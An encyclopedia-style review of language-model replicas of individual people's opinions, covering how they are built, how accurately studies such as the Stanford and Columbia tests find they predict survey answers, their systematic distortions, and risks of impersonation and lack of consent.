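# Language model replicas of real people's opinions: accuracy, uses and risks

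## What a replica of a person's opinions is and how it is built

A replica of a person's opinions is a language model set up to answer questions as one identifiable person would. The questions might be about how far she trusts the courts, whether she would pay more for a greener car, or how she would reply to a colleague who wants a loan. The person it copies is called the original. Researchers and vendors also call replicas digital twins, clones, generative agents or AI doubles. Market researchers put questions to replicas of consumers, social scientists use replicas to test surveys before paying for real respondents, and companies sell bereaved families chatbots modelled on the dead.

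*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions that still distinguish such a model well. It must target a specific individual, generate new behaviour rather than replay a recording, and do so interactively, in response to whatever people put to it. Several related technologies meet only some of these conditions.

A synthetic sample imitates a population rather than particular people. Its makers tell a model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman with a degree who votes Green, and they judge the result by whether the simulated group answers as the real population does. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that a researcher can combine replicas of individuals into any segment she likes, but cannot separate a simulated segment into individuals. A set of replicas can also match a population without matching the people in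 it. Ahn, Mao and Lee observe in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) that if the replicas' answers to a question have the right average and spread, randomly shuffling those answers among the replicas preserves both but assigns the predictions to the wrong people.

A replica copies what a person would say, whereas a voice or video deepfake copies how they look or sound, usually in a clip prepared in advance. The two are easy to combine, since a replica can write the script for a cloned voice. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh argue in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) that text is harder to police than video, because a short email carries too little signal for a reliable watermark and an impersonator can run the model on a laptop, where no company can audit its use.

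An assistant adapted to its user's tastes is even more similar to a replica. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call personalisation "a type of mirror image" of what a replica does, because the assistant is meant to give the best response to the user, while the replica is meant to give the user's own response. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agents customised for a user from agents that replicate the user. The distinction is less clear in products. An assistant that drafts its user's emails becomes a replica once it replies as she would to people who think she wrote the reply herself.

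The popular label "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a machine, kept up to date with sensor data. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object that the label makes replicas sound more precise than they are. The objection is hard to answer on at least one point, because most replicas are based on an interview or archive that stops at some date, while the person's opinions continue to change.

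### How a language model comes to answer as one person

Given a passage of text, a language model computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next, written p(next token | text so far). During training, software runs the model over a very large body of writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine p, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce an answer, the software draws a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A builder who wants one person's answers can therefore change either the text so far or the weights.

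Changing a model's prompt is easier than changing its weights. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt with an instruction to imitate the speaker. An in-context replica like this leaves the model's weights unchanged. The format of the prompt makes some difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a raw list of a person's past questions and answers produced more accurate replicas than a prose summary with all three models they tried, at least when they supplied all the data they had.

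When an archive is too long for a prompt, or mostly irrelevant to the question, the software can use retrieval to select the relevant passages. It turns every stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages of similar meaning. It then does the same with the question and copies the closest passages into the prompt. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on public figures, retrieving the 100 exchanges from a person's earlier interviews that were most similar to each new question. A language model rated, on a five-point scale, how closely the replicas' answers matched what the person really said. The replicas scored 3.52 with retrieved exchanges and 3.38 with 100 exchanges picked at random, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

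Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on the person's own text, which makes the model more likely to reproduce that person's vocabulary and habits. Emails do not come with instructions, so the builders of one email imitator, described by Iofinova and colleagues, had a language model take each real email and write an instruction to which the email would be the perfect response. They then trained the imitator on these pairs of instructions and emails.

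Until a few years ago this meant keeping a complete copy of a very large model for each person. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) removed that need with low-rank adaptation. Suppose a layer of the model has a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The method freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The adapter's rank is 8, the width of B. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report that the technique can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold.

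The thin matrices form an adapter, a small file that plugs into a shared model. At rank 8, *SPRInG* (2026), a system that keeps a model adapted to each of its users, needs 6 to 12 megabytes per person. Iofinova and colleagues cite work in which about 75 emails were enough to imitate a writer's style nearly as well as hundreds were, by one standard measure of word overlap. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs around $1,200. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating the text. These costs are for imitating a person's style, so they are little help in estimating what it would take to get her opinions right.

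Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, use a method between prompting and fine-tuning. They compress a person's posts into 128 numbers, which a small trained network expands into 24 vectors. These vectors go before the prompt and act like a wordless system instruction. The language model's weights don't change, and refining the numbers for a new person takes about 30 seconds.

Two studies suggest that fine-tuning picks up how a person talks more readily than what the person thinks. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built replicas of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped more with questions about preferences and views. Combinations of the two did best overall. Li and colleagues found a similar split with a small open model. Compared with putting 100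 interview answers in the prompt, training a separate adapter for each person raised the match with the person's inferred personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person from 13.8% to 16.6%. The evidence is limited, because Guo and colleagues studied only one person and both teams fine-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which have limited room for facts.

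### One person's text or many people's answers

People discussing replicas often use "fine-tuning" for two procedures without distinguishing them. The one described so far is training on one person's own text. The resulting adapter imitates that person and is of no use for anyone else. Whoever has both the adapter file and the base model has the replica.

Other researchers train a model on the answers of thousands of people so that it gets better at predicting anyone's answers from a description of that person. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a single model, Chiron, to measure psychological traits, predict individual behaviour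 and match the distribution of answers in a population. Such a model replicates a particular person only when the prompt includes that person's data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions they planned to ask. This improved its predictions for new people when the prompt contained their interviews and surveys, but most of the gain vanished when the prompt contained only demographic facts.

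When Li and colleagues trained a single shared adapter to copy 1,000 public figures, the match with each figure's personality fell to 61.4%, from 74.8% for the same model without fine-tuning. Training on all the figures together seems to have blurred the differences between them.

A model that simulates a population better does not necessarily simulate individuals better. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on many participants' survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Ahn and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted what is peculiar to a person on a particular question, after removing the average answer and that person's general tendency to answer high or low. They estimate that this peculiar part makes up roughly 48% of the variation around the average answer.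 Of those 48 percentage points, the untuned model recovered 4.3 and the fine-tuned model 1.7. Park and colleagues' result may be more favourable partly because their training data included the target questions, whereas this model's training data came from earlier surveys.

The distinction matters for consent as well as accuracy. An operator can use a model built from many people's answers to replicate someone who contributed none of them, just by pasting in her data. The people who did contribute may never be replicated themselves.

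### What the builder feeds in

Interviews record people's reasons as well as their opinions. Park and colleagues borrowed the interview protocol of the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States, which starts with the person's life story and goes on to family, money and encounters with the police. The interviewer's follow-up questions let people say more about what they think is important. For public figures, recorded interviews often already exist. The 1,000 public figures in Li and colleagues' collection had an average of 11.5 hours each.

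Survey histories are the plainest record of people's opinions. Their standard wording makes people comparable, but they cover only the topics survey designers chose to ask about. Kinzinger and Hartmann built their replicas from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with more than 900 questions and answers per respondent in the 2023 round alone. They chose it because it resembles the data firms accumulate through loyalty programmes and repeat surveys. A company could therefore use answers it already holds to build replicas of customers who intended only to fill in a questionnaire.

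Emails and private messages show a person's phrasing and humour, and the views they mention in passing. Guo and colleagues' replica matched the volunteer's real wording more closely as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth. Beyond that, the match levelled off and slightly declined, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest messages. Private archives also contain the words of everyone the person wrote to. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when commercial assistants began to connect to such archives, the strongest public objection to one release was made on behalf of those correspondents, who had never agreed to it.

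Social media posts are the easiest material for a stranger to gather, but how well they reveal a person varies. Cho and Cheong's method used 8 to 64 posts per person and reproduced the self-reported personality types of one forum's members fairly well (0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a second dataset, which had scores from a standard personality test, the correlation between the imitated and real personalities was about 0.2 at best.

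Published work contains a writer's considered positions, often after editing, and leaves out most of the rest of the writer's life. Annoni and colleagues give the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit. A model trained only on his books might produce new arguments in his manner, but the books would give it no information about his passion for photography. If asked for his favourite place to take pictures, it would have to report that it lacked the information or guess from general knowledge. Similarly, when the data don't cover a person's opinion on a subject, the base model generates a plausible one, and the reader has no easy way to distinguish it from an opinion based on the data.

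### From a parody account to a thousand participants

Programs that imitate individual people are older than chatbots. In 2016 a researcher at MIT released DeepDrumpf, a satirical program that wrote tweets in the style of Donald Trump. The style was recognisable, but the tweets were mostly incoherent, and users could not steer the program by asking it questions.

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) listed 21 risks. Under fraud and manipulation, they described models fine-tuned on an individual's past speech. They wrote that a scammer could use such a model to pose as a victim's relative, or to test which messages would sway the person it copied. They classed the risk as "anticipated", meaning that its likelihood still had to be established.

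*Mimetic Models* followed in 2022 and grew out of work on chess. In a companion article for general readers, also titled *Mimetic models*, McIlroy-Young recalls that the team had trained networks to predict the moves of individual players. An opponent could practise against such a copy of a player, but when the team prepared to publicise the code, they found no guidance on releasing this kind of model and no settled name for it. The article also mentions an early replica in language, a version of GPT-3 made from Daniel Dennett's writings, with his permission, to answer philosophical questions as he would.

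Projects like these copied one person, or a few, for whom a large public record existed. In a study first posted in November 2024 and since rerun on newer models, Park and colleagues used one standard procedure to copy more than a thousand ordinary people. After that study, research teams could order replicas of a whole panel of people. Park and colleagues also compared each replica with the person it copied. The best in-context replicas matched 72.8% of the participants' answers to a long-running social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

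### Who builds it, who asks, who agreed and who knows

The same adapter file can be used for convenience or for fraud. McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish between the person the model copies (the target), the person who builds it (the creator), the person who runs it (the operator) and the person who deals with it (the interactor). One person may fill several of these roles. A tutor who trains a model on her own emails to keep up with her students is the target, creator and operator. If her employer requires the model and runs it while she is away, she is only the target, and her reputation depends on replies she has not read.

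Whether the person being copied consented is a separate question from who built the replica. Dennett gave his permission. Li and colleagues worked from public recordings and withheld the names, transcripts and trained adapters because of the risk of impersonation. It also matters whether the audience knows that a program wrote the replies. A student who knows this can discount a reply they would otherwise take for their tutor's own. But disclosure does not resolve every objection. A job applicant who builds a replica of his interviewer and rehearses against it for a week deceives nobody, since only he reads its answers, but the interviewer might still mind very much.

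## Tests on survey answers withheld from the replica

Researchers usually test how closely a replica matches a person by asking both the same questions. They collect a lot of information about the person, withhold some of her answers, build the replica from the rest and have it predict the withheld answers. The simplest score is raw accuracy, the share of withheld answers that the replica predicts exactly.

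Raw accuracy is hard to interpret because people don't always give the same answer twice. Someone who has "some" confidence in banks in June may tick "hardly any" in July without having changed her mind. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions again, usually two weeks later, and count how often the two answers agree. They then divide the replica's accuracy by this retest figure to get its normalised accuracy. A normalised accuracy of 100% means the replica matches the person's first answers as often as her own second answers do.

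### The Stanford study

The most thorough test of this kind is the 18 November 2026 version of the Stanford study by Park and colleagues. A survey company recruited the 1,052 participants to fit census quotas for age, race, education and other traits. In the first round, they talked to the AI interviewer and answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

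The team then built five replicas of each participant, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The replicas differed only in what the prompt said about the person:

- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and ideology)
- a short paragraph she had written about herself
- her interview
- her survey answers
- her interview and survey answers together

Each prompt asked for up to four answers, and the software first removed those questions and their answers from the survey data in the prompt. The interview could also have revealed answers, because some of its questions overlapped with the GSS. The team checked all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions and dropped 27 GSS questions that had a near-duplicate in the interview, which left 150.

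On these 150 questions, replicas built from demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, and those built from self-written paragraphs were no better, at 59.7%. Replicas built from interviews alone reached 69.4%, and those built from survey answers alone reached 69.3%. Using both interviews and survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, compared with the retest figure of 79.5%.

Interviews much shorter than two hours would have produced most of the gain in accuracy. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by less than one point, so the replicas seem to have relied almost entirely on what people said rather than how they said it.

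In 2024, press reports and vendors repeated the claim that the study's replicas were "85%" accurate. This was a normalised figure for replicas running on an older model, GPT-4o. The current version of the study drops near-duplicate questions and reports 83% for the same kind of replica. The raw accuracy of these replicas is 65.6%, so they got about one answer in three wrong.

Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points for every kind of replica, including the demographic ones. The personal data added about 12 points with either model. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

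### What the percentages mean

A program with no information about a person can still score well on a survey by always giving the most common answer to each question. In the Stanford sample, this method scores 59.3%. Dividing this by the retest figure of 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 75%, even though the program gives everyone the same answers.

It is more informative to ask how far a replica gets from the commonest answer towards the retest figure. For the replicas with both interviews and surveys, the two calculations are:

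normalised accuracy = 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%

share of the distance covered = (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%

Both calculations in the table use the averages that Park and colleagues report. Their own normalised figures are as much as one point higher because they divide for each person before averaging.

| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
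|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Replicas given five demographic facts about a person are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer to each question. Their normalised accuracy is 76%, compared with 92% for the best replicas, which makes the demographic facts seem to account for most of the accuracy.

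Accuracy on a single question can be even more misleading. The GSS asks whether people would approve of a policeman striking a citizen who had said vulgar things to him, and nearly everyone says no. In the GPT-4o run, the replicas were right 94% of the time and had a normalised accuracy of 100%. But the correlation between their answers and the participants' was −0.01, so the replicas could not pick out the few people who would approve.

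The comparison with the most common answer also has a weakness, because finding that answer requires surveying people. For a question nobody has asked before, someone building a replica would have to guess it. Where public data exist, they are a close substitute. The most common answers in the 2022 GSS, which the team could have looked up before recruiting anyone, matched 56.3% of participants' answers on the 132 questions the surveys shared.

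The retest figure is not a strict upper limit on a replica's accuracy. Suppose a woman wavers on a question and says "agree" nine times out of ten. Two of her answers, given independently, match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, whereas a program that always predicts "agree" is right 90% of the time. Normalised accuracy can therefore exceed 100%, and on a few GSS questions it did. But people may remember their first answers after only two weeks, which would raise the retest figure and make it harder for a replica to match. Park and colleagues found some sign of this, since their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions than the GSS's long-term panels would suggest. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

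### Facts are easier than opinions

Many of the 150 questions, such as whether a person has a supervisor at work, aren't about opinions. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and look for the answer to each question. It found the answer stated outright for 32% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but for only 2% of those about politics and voting. The model could often work out an answer from something else the person had said. One participant, for example, had been on disability benefits for 17 years and so presumably had no supervisor.

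To compare topics fairly, the team used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On facts and behaviour, the interview replicas reached 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the participants' own retest. On political attitudes, they reached only 0.28, compared with 0.56. Adding the survey answers raised the political figure to 0.41. So for learning a person's opinions, an interview of this kind is less useful than the overall score suggests, and a list of the person's other opinions is more useful.

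Personality scores improved with richer data as well. The questionnaire rates people from 1 to 5 on five traits, such as extraversion and openness. The correlation between a replica's five scores and the person's was 0.73 with demographic facts and 0.86 with interview and survey answers, while the retest gave 0.95. This correlation is generous, because a replica gets credit for knowing that most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. The average error tells us more. Demographic replicas missed by 0.65 points per trait, exactly the error from giving everyone the sample average, and the best replicas missed by 0.47. The retest error was 0.30. (The preregistered normalised score for the best replicas is a perfect 1.00 here, which is another reason to distrust that measure.)

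The games were the study's closest measure of actual behavior, and the extra data didn't reduce the replicas' error on them. In one game, participants decided how to split $5 with a stranger. In another, they chose how much of $4 to put into a shared pot that the experimenters would double and divide equally among four players. On a scale from 0 to 1 for each game, the demographic replicas were off by 0.27 on average and the replicas with interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on retest. The richer replicas were slightly better at ranking participants by generosity, but the correlation was only about 0.11, compared with 0.44 on retest. No participant said in the transcripts how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

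### Fine-tuning and older statistical methods

Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. When given a new person's interview and survey answers, it scored 75.2%, the best result in the study. This is 79% of the way from the score for always guessing the most common answer to the retest figure. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 69.0%. A version trained and tested with demographic facts alone scored 62.2%.

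Gradient-boosted decision trees, a much older, standard statistical method that uses no language model, came close to the 75.2%. The team trained them to predict each GSS answer from a person's other survey answers and demographic facts. The trees scored 72.6%, practically the same as the best Opus 5.5 replicas, but training them required about 840 other people's answers to each question. With 200, they scored 69.8%, about the same as the interview replicas. So a company that has already asked a few hundred customers a question can predict the remaining customers' answers about as well without a language model. Unlike the trees, a replica can attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

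### Eight distortions in the sample as a whole

A set of replicas can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions. The last column of the table shows the value for the real participants.

| Distortion and how it is measured | Demographic replicas | Interview and survey replicas | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages: shift in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
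| Compressed variance: spread of answers relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distorted distributions: distance from participants' answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Over-correlated items: average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Attitudes on one dimension: share of variation along a single axis | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Ideological sorting: average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
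| Amplified experimental effects: typical size relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality: excess towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap across measures. The fine-tuned Qwen model closed 69%. Neither reduced the replicas' hyper-rationality. For example, participants put 74% of their money into the shared pot, while the best Opus 5.5 replicas put in 56%.

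Some of these distortions would arise with any method that gives its best guess for each person, because best guesses leave out unusual answers. The decision trees' answers also varied too little, with 0.85 of the participants' spread, but the trees exaggerated the links between questions less than the replicas did. A replica of a conservative tends to give conservative answers about everything, more consistently than real conservatives do.

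Because the replicas amplify effects, a researcher who used them to decide how many people to recruit for an experiment would recruit far too few. In one experiment, participants recalled either stepping into a quarrel between friends or staying out of it, then rated how beneficial stepping in had been or would have been. The two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations among real people and by 5.2 among the replicas. Based on the interview replicas' effects, the four experiments with a clear effect would need between 3 and 20 participants per group. Based on the real effects, they would need 21 to 145. The fine-tuned model got the typical effect size right, but only after training on other participants' responses to the same experiments, so its result is not evidence that it could predict the effect size in a new experiment.

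### Twin-2K-500 and attempts to organise survey histories

The Stanford interviews are not public, so other teams often test their methods on Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions each, on topics from personality and reasoning to spending. Researchers usually withhold 88 of these questions, which come from classic experiments on biased judgement and from a survey about whether people would buy certain products at certain prices. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that replicas built from the other answers are about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalisation. Researchers at Columbia University later used replicas of the same panel in a large study of new questions.

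In two 2026 papers, a group at the University of Chicago tested whether replicas would do better with the same information in a more useful form. For *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model rewrite each person's answers as a three-part profile of their background, decision-making and values. For 100 people, the profile beat the raw list of answers by 1.3 points with one small model and 1.2 with another. Most of the gain came from the part about values, and encouraging the model to draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference. However, the purchase questions make up a third of the scored answers but only one of the 17 tasks, and when every task counts equally, the overall gain remains statistically significant with only one of the two models.

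The group's other paper dealt with the purchase questions alone. A typical one shows a 30-pack of juice pouches at $9.43 and asks whether the person would buy it. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, wanted to find out which of a person's 500 answers mattered for such decisions. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposes traits that might matter.
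2. The software collects each person's evidence on each trait from her other answers. It keeps a trait only if adding this evidence improves predictions for a training group of 20 people and 20 products.
3. It compares rules for combining the remaining traits and keeps the rule that predicts best.

Two of six proposed traits survived, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and together they drew on just seven survey questions.

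The team then tested the result on 30 new people and 20 new products. With the full survey history in its prompt, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted 57.3% of the participants' first answers and 55.8% of their second. With the seven selected answers and the rule, it predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. Three other models with the full history, including the larger GPT-5.4, did not detectably beat nano with the selected answers and the rule.

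The improvement is real, but the starting point was very low. Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no answers right, and the participants themselves repeated their answer 85.0% of the time, so the improved replicas close only about 35% of the gap between those two figures. People apparently have quite stable views on what they would buy, but 500 answers about their character and habits contain little information about those views.

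### Replicas from existing household panels

The data in Twin-2K-500 and the Stanford study were collected for building replicas, whereas Kinzinger and Hartmann used answers that a German household panel had already collected. They built replicas of 500 respondents with three open models and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, which isn't directly comparable with the lower Stanford figure because their score gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a replica that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 83%.

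Partial credit makes high scores easy to get. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over such a seven-point scale and a program answers 4 for everyone. Its average error is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7, or about 1.7 steps, which gives an accuracy of 71%. The same program would score 14% if only exact matches counted. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also report whether the replicas put people in the right order on each question. The best correlation was 0.59, which is good evidence that the replicas picked up real differences between people. More data improved both measures, though the last quarter of the questions, which had the least varied answers, added little for their cost.

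*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel for a harder test. It built replicas from people's answers before 2023 and compared the replicas' answers with those the same people gave from 2023 on. The held-out questions also came from different questionnaires. In one of the two tasks, the replicas used answers to one-off surveys on particular topics to predict answers to the panel's regular surveys on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics.

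In that task, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of the answers when it had no information about the person. With 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and type of household, it matched 50.7%. With a summary of the person's earlier answers, plus the most relevant of those answers word for word, it matched 53.1%. The best result with any model was 53.6%. Years of survey history therefore improved on the background facts by only two or three points, compared with the Stanford team's gain of 12.

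The Dutch replicas were more useful for describing the population. The distance between their distribution of answers and the real one fell from 0.53 to about 0.31 with GPT-5.4, on a measure where 0 means identical. But when Jia and colleagues grouped people by their answers and did the same with the replicas, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common. The replicas did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people who answer like most others, which are also the cases where a replica is least needed.

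### What held-out survey answers cannot show

The contrast between the Dutch and American results suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how similar the withheld questions are to those in the prompt. The GSS includes questions on whether sex before marriage is wrong and whether it is wrong for 14- to 16-year-olds. When a survey replica in the Stanford study predicted one of these answers, its prompt could include the other. Opus 5.5 judged that a person's remaining survey answers stated or implied the withheld answer for 55% of the questions. The success of the decision trees also suggests that similarity matters, since they used only statistical links between answers. The 72.8% figure may therefore not hold for topics on which the original person has never said anything similar.

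The Stanford survey replicas used answers from the first round to predict other answers from the same round. When the team compared the predictions with second-round answers instead, the survey replicas scored 1.6 points lower and the interview replicas 0.9 points lower. Survey answers may partly reflect a person's mood when filling in the survey. The two weeks between rounds are too short to show how quickly a replica goes out of date.

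A more basic limit is that these tests compare a replica with what people say about themselves. If someone exaggerates how often she votes, a replica that repeats the exaggeration is scored as correct. Participants in Twin-2K-500 did not have to pay for the juice they were asked about. The Stanford games did involve a few dollars, and they are the part of that study in which interviews and surveys failed to improve the predictions. A replica with good survey scores may therefore not be able to predict what the person will do.

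Choosing one of five answers is also a narrow task. A replica can choose the right one for reasons that the person it copies would find absurd, and its score would be the same. All of these studies relied on people's answers to researchers' questions about large parts of their lives. A replica built from a colleague's emails would lack that coverage, and the emails may contain nothing about the colleague's religion, health or vote.

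## Tests on new questions, and the errors replicas make

People who pay for replicas often want predictions about things unlike anything in the data, such as a customer's reaction to a product that did not exist when she filled in the questionnaire. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University tested replicas on a wide range of new questions. Their results were much worse than Stanford's.

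### The Columbia mega-study

Between April and June 2025, the team invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies on subjects including hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and political donations. 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, recording in advance which answers they would compare.

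Each replica was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, over half of them from personality tests. The replica then answered the same new questions as the person. The accuracy score gave partial credit for near misses, as Kinzinger and Hartmann's did.

The table compares the replicas with three simpler predictors. The third column shows accuracy as the average error, in points, on a scale from 1 to 7.

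| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average miss, in steps | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 2.2 | 0.00 |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. Even GPT-4.1 with no information about anyone came within 0.014 of the full replicas. (Its correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model reacted to the wording.)

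The 500 answers raised the correlation, but 0.20 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, replicas with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The replicas were not very good at describing the whole group either. Their average answer to a question differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from polling ten people.

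Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. The best result came from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, set to zero. This raised the correlation to 0.23 and the accuracy to 0.752. A summary a tenth as long as the full list of answers worked about as well.

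Replicas did relatively well on questions about conflict, personality and how people interact with technology. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, apparently because they chose the respectable answer too often.

Experts had trouble anticipating such errors. The team asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both the participants and the replicas. The effect among participants fell within the margin of error of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect among replicas fell outside it in three. A researcher's intuition is therefore probably a poor guide to which simulated results to trust.

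### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. The first is too little individuality, since the replicas' answers varied less than the participants' did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a seven-point scale, a replica's answer was on average 1.5 points from the person's, but only about one point from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without any data about that person. The personal data moved the answers in roughly the right direction but not far enough.

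The second distortion is stereotyping. Scimex's news release on the study, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* (2026), gives the example of a replica that answers as an average woman rather than as an individual woman. The full replicas' answers differed by only 0.8 steps from those of replicas given just the 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on demographics and makes little use of the other information it is given.

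This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If a person's answers to new questions are mostly unpredictable, the best possible guesses will stay close to the average for people like her, while her real answers will vary widely around it. Even an ideal replica would then be closer to the demographic replica than to her. The same objection applies to the comparison with the model given no information about the person. Stronger evidence is that replicas built from 500 answers were no more accurate than those built from 14 demographic facts.

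Third, the replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. The scoring may explain part of this Columbia result, since moderates may choose middling answers more often and partial credit favours replicas that do the same. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that polls of digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

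Fourth, the replicas' answers expressed opinions that their originals did not share. Compared with the participants' answers, they more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and they showed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also more favourable to technology, with readier acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less objection to targeted advertising as intrusive, though the replicas reported using Netflix and TikTok less. The replicas also rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had come up with them. A company that used such replicas to test customers' reactions to an AI product would get overly favourable answers.

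The fifth distortion is excess rationality. On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, the replicas tended to show perfect knowledge that the participants lacked. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly inferior version of it appears beside it.

An exception to this pattern involves the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option has been preselected for them. The replicas did not show this effect in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. If so, tests that reuse famous experiments will make replicas seem more human than they are.

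### Why the Columbia and Stanford results differ

At Stanford, replicas were 12 percentage points more accurate with interviews and survey answers than with demographic facts, whereas at Columbia personal data raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The main reason is probably that the Stanford data contained more information about the questions.

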